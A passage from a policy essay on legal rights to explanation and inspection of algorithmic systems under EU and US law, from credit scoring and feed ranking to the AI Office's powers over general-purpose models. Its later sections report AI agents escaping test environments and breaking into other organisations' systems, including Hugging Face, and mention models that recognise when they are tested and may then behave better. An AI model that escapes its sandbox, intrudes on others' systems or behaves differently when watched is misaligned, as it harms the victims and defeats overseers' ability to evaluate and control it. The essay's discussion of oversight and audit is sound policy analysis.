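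In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had not told the customer enough, and the decision became final. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, refused on the grounds that the agency had met its duty, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

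In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person has a right to an explanation, in plain and concise language, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, but a company can't refuse to give an explanation because its system is too complicated. The court said it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

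A company can meet this standard without understanding its network's internal computation, because it can vary an application and see how the score changes. It therefore can't use premise 2, the claim that nobody can inspect how these systems reach their outputs, to justify giving no explanation. The explanation also gives the customer roughly what Vredenburgh thought people need, a chance to correct an error or contest a criterion.

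The weak point is that a true answer can be a selective one. Suppose that a lender gives 2 points for every €1,000 of income and 5 for every year at the current address, takes off 3 for every €1,000 of debt, and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with €25,000 of income, €4,000 of debt and one year at her address scores

2 × 25 + 5 × 1 − 3 × 4 = 43

The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have qualified with €8,500 more income. She would also have qualified after another three and a half years at the same address. She might well want to contest the use of time at her address, because it counts against recent arrivals to the country. The ruling helps her a little, since the explanation must let her understand which of her data the lender used, but it doesn't clearly oblige the lender to reveal how much each item counted.

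She also can't check whether an explanation is true. According to the court in Vienna, the information the phone customer received suggested that she was creditworthy, the opposite of the actual result. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but it didn't adopt the expert's list as the remedy.

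This arrangement is sensible because the customer gets reasons she can use, and someone with more power and expertise can inspect the formula behind them. But it depends on officials who are willing to inspect the formula, and in this case they weren't. More than five years passed between the final Austrian decision and the European ruling, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

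The GDPR's other limit is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to escape it by having a clerk approve each result. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice partly closed this gap by treating a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. The article still doesn't apply if a clerk has real discretion, even if automation bias means the clerk hardly ever overrides the automated result.

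### Reasons when a person signs the decision

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers some of these mixed decisions. *Article 86* applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in practice it fills gaps in the GDPR.

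It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and the chapter containing Article 86 has no later start date. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed three sections of a different chapter, including the one that determines which systems count as high-risk. That section applies to lending, hiring and benefits only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to a list of systems that is already in the Act. The lender's argument seems slightly stronger, but only a court can settle the question.

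The United States has had a simpler rule for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The rule applies whether a person or a neural network made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Regulators can withdraw their guidance on how the rule applies to complex models, or stop enforcing it, but only Congress can repeal the duty itself because it is set by statute.

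American applicants are entitled to less explanation than the phone customer in Vienna. The official commentary on the regulation says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" would be an acceptable reason on its own. An applicant could use it to dispute a wrong address, but she couldn't tell whether moving house had lowered her score by 2 points or 20.

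### What users and researchers may see of a feed

The DSA regulates online platforms in the EU, and its strictest rules apply to those with more than 45 million monthly users there. Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

This tells users something about the objective, but a vague description can satisfy the legal wording and still leave out what matters. In the earlier example with two posts, which post came first depended on whether a reply counted more or less than 5.25 times as much as a like. The statement "replies count more than likes" would be true if a reply counted twice as much, which puts post A first, or ten times as much, which puts post B first.

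Article 38 gives users a choice rather than an explanation by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court found that Meta had made this option too hard to find and keep on Facebook and Instagram. It ordered the company to respect users' choice when they reopened the app. Article 38 can therefore change a product without anyone inspecting a model. It does less to remedy effects that have already happened, because people who left X's ranked feed kept the opinions they had formed there.

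Under Article 40(4), researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal platform data that they need to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. If the regulator approves the application, the platform must provide the data, but it can ask for changes on the ground that disclosure would threaten its security or trade secrets. The application procedure took effect only on 29 October 2025. Because a platform's objection can delay even an approved application, the procedure's success depends on how many applications produce usable data and how long they take.

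It is also uncertain whether researchers can use Article 40(4) to get source code, because, as Bekavac and Mayer point out, the article neither mentions code nor excludes it. Regulators are in a stronger position because Article 40(3) already lets them demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic. Hardly anyone has experience inspecting source code in an audit. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, had examined source code directly.

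Even with a legal right to see the code, outsiders can't confirm from the code alone that it is the code the platform runs. A regulator could test this by giving the same posts and user histories to the live system and the disclosed one and comparing the results. If the two agreed on all 300 independently chosen cases, the regulator could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that they disagree in less than about 1% of cases. The test would work only if the platform couldn't tell which users were the inspectors.

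The platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. These audits can catch missing documents and ignored procedures, but an auditor has to know what to measure. Bekavac and Mayer cite Meßmer and Degeling's warning that, without concrete methods, the audits could amount to "audit-washing".

In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. It found that the blue verification badge misled users, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X had obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. All three faults concern information that X could easily have provided or corrected, and proving them didn't require anyone to understand a neural network. The decision didn't settle whether X's ranking harms its users, which is evidently much harder to prove than that a company has withheld data. The Commission has been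 investigating that question separately, and has opened a further investigation into the use of the language model Grok.

### What the Commission may inspect in a language model

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has the strongest powers of inspection. *Article 92* of the Act lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the company is obeying the Act when the company's documents don't settle the question. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information as the foundation of the scheme, because the office can't judge compliance without reliable facts about a model.

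The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask a company for a model's source code, its weights and access to the machines that host it. The Commission may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running, and for any access that the company's own employees have. Outside experts can do the work after the Commission checks whether they have had contracts with the company or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

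The right to modify a running model is probably the most valuable. It would let the Commission's experts suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether it then behaves worse, as Anthropic's researchers have done. The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of the experts' work, so the company couldn't use the logs to train its next model to pass.

Even with full access, the Commission's experts couldn't fully explain a model, because they would face the same limits as the laboratories' own researchers. They might find a dangerous behavior, but they couldn't certify that the model has none.

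Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before formally opening proceedings.

Some rules can be checked with much less access than this. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An inspector can look for a breach by using the product. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission used the DSA to question Google, Apple and Meta about whether such apps were available through their services.

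### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 24 August the office sent its first formal questions to companies that provide general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

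In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent them more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

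Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This seriously limits the power to ask questions, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The power to evaluate a model directly is meant for that situation.

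There was no sign by early December that the Commission had used it on either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Nearly five months after the attack, it was still assessing written answers. That pace may be reasonable for a new office building a legal case, but it is far too slow to stop an agent during an attack that lasts three days.

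The companies may also be able to argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

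The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, since the harm to Hugging Face was as great as a released product would have caused. But the exemption was written for tests that stay inside a laboratory, and its wording could lead to a long legal dispute. If the companies won, the EU's best power of inspection would not cover the stage at which the most serious agent incidents so far took place.

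### The delay for high-risk systems

The duties that would matter most to a benefit claimant or a job applicant have not yet taken effect. They include keeping technical documents and logs, and designing systems so that a person can understand and override them. The Act also requires developers to help that person guard against automation bias. The July 2026 amendment delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, lending and benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

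The European Union explained in the amendment that technical standards were late, many governments hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and compliance without either would have cost far more. This argument is fair to companies, which can't easily follow a standard that doesn't exist, but harder to defend to the people affected, because governments and standards bodies caused the delay.

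Older systems get even more time. A developer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts the final deadline for public authorities in August 2030. A risk model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal could therefore run for almost four more years before all of these duties applied to it. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to make needed improvements to old designs.

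### Voluntary access in the United States

The United States relies much more on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company could show its auditor very little or ignore the findings without breaking the law.

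California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't let the state inspect the models themselves. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should do the checking. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Registration is more modest but carries less risk, since private certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient.

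In September 2026 Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting evaluators from independent organisations work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has at least partly followed through, because METR based its November review on internal data and interviews with staff, but the company redacted a lot of the result. Before Altman's promise, OpenAI had let METR study its agents' messages after the attack on Hugging Face, but only for a single investigation.

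Evaluators who work inside a laboratory every day could have an advantage over regulators because they can see models before release, when European law may not apply, and can raise the alarm within hours. But the company can end the arrangement whenever it dislikes their findings. A law that required embedded evaluators but gave laboratories no say in their dismissal would combine the advantages of evaluators and regulators.

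### The case against disclosure

Disclosure costs small firms a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones. A €200,000 audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns €2 million a year, but 0.001% of the revenue of one that earns €20 billion. A rule meant to restrain large companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors. The usual answer is to exempt small firms, as the DSA does by reserving its strictest duties for platforms with more than 45 million users. Exemptions work less well for decisions about individuals, since a small lender can harm an applicant as much as a large one can. But explaining one decision to an applicant costs far less than an audit.

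The other common objection is that disclosure helps people who want to cheat, which is clearly true of some systems. A spammer who had read the code of the 2008 Twitter bot could have stayed just under its limit on links. Bekavac and Mayer note that people have also searched X's published code for ways to reach a wider audience.

However, secrecy offers less protection than companies claim. Publishers worked out that Facebook's feed rewarded divisive posts by watching which posts did well, without seeing the formula. Professional manipulators have the resources for that kind of testing, while ordinary users and most researchers don't, so secrecy partly helps the manipulators. In lending, an applicant who learns that debt counted against her and pays it off hasn't cheated. If she could raise her score without becoming more likely to repay, the lender has learned that its measure was poor.

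The objection also applies mostly to publication. A regulator can examine a spam filter without telling spammers how it works, and the Commission's experts must keep a company's secrets. The phone customer in Vienna needed a truthful reason and an official prepared to check it, not publication of the agency's formula.
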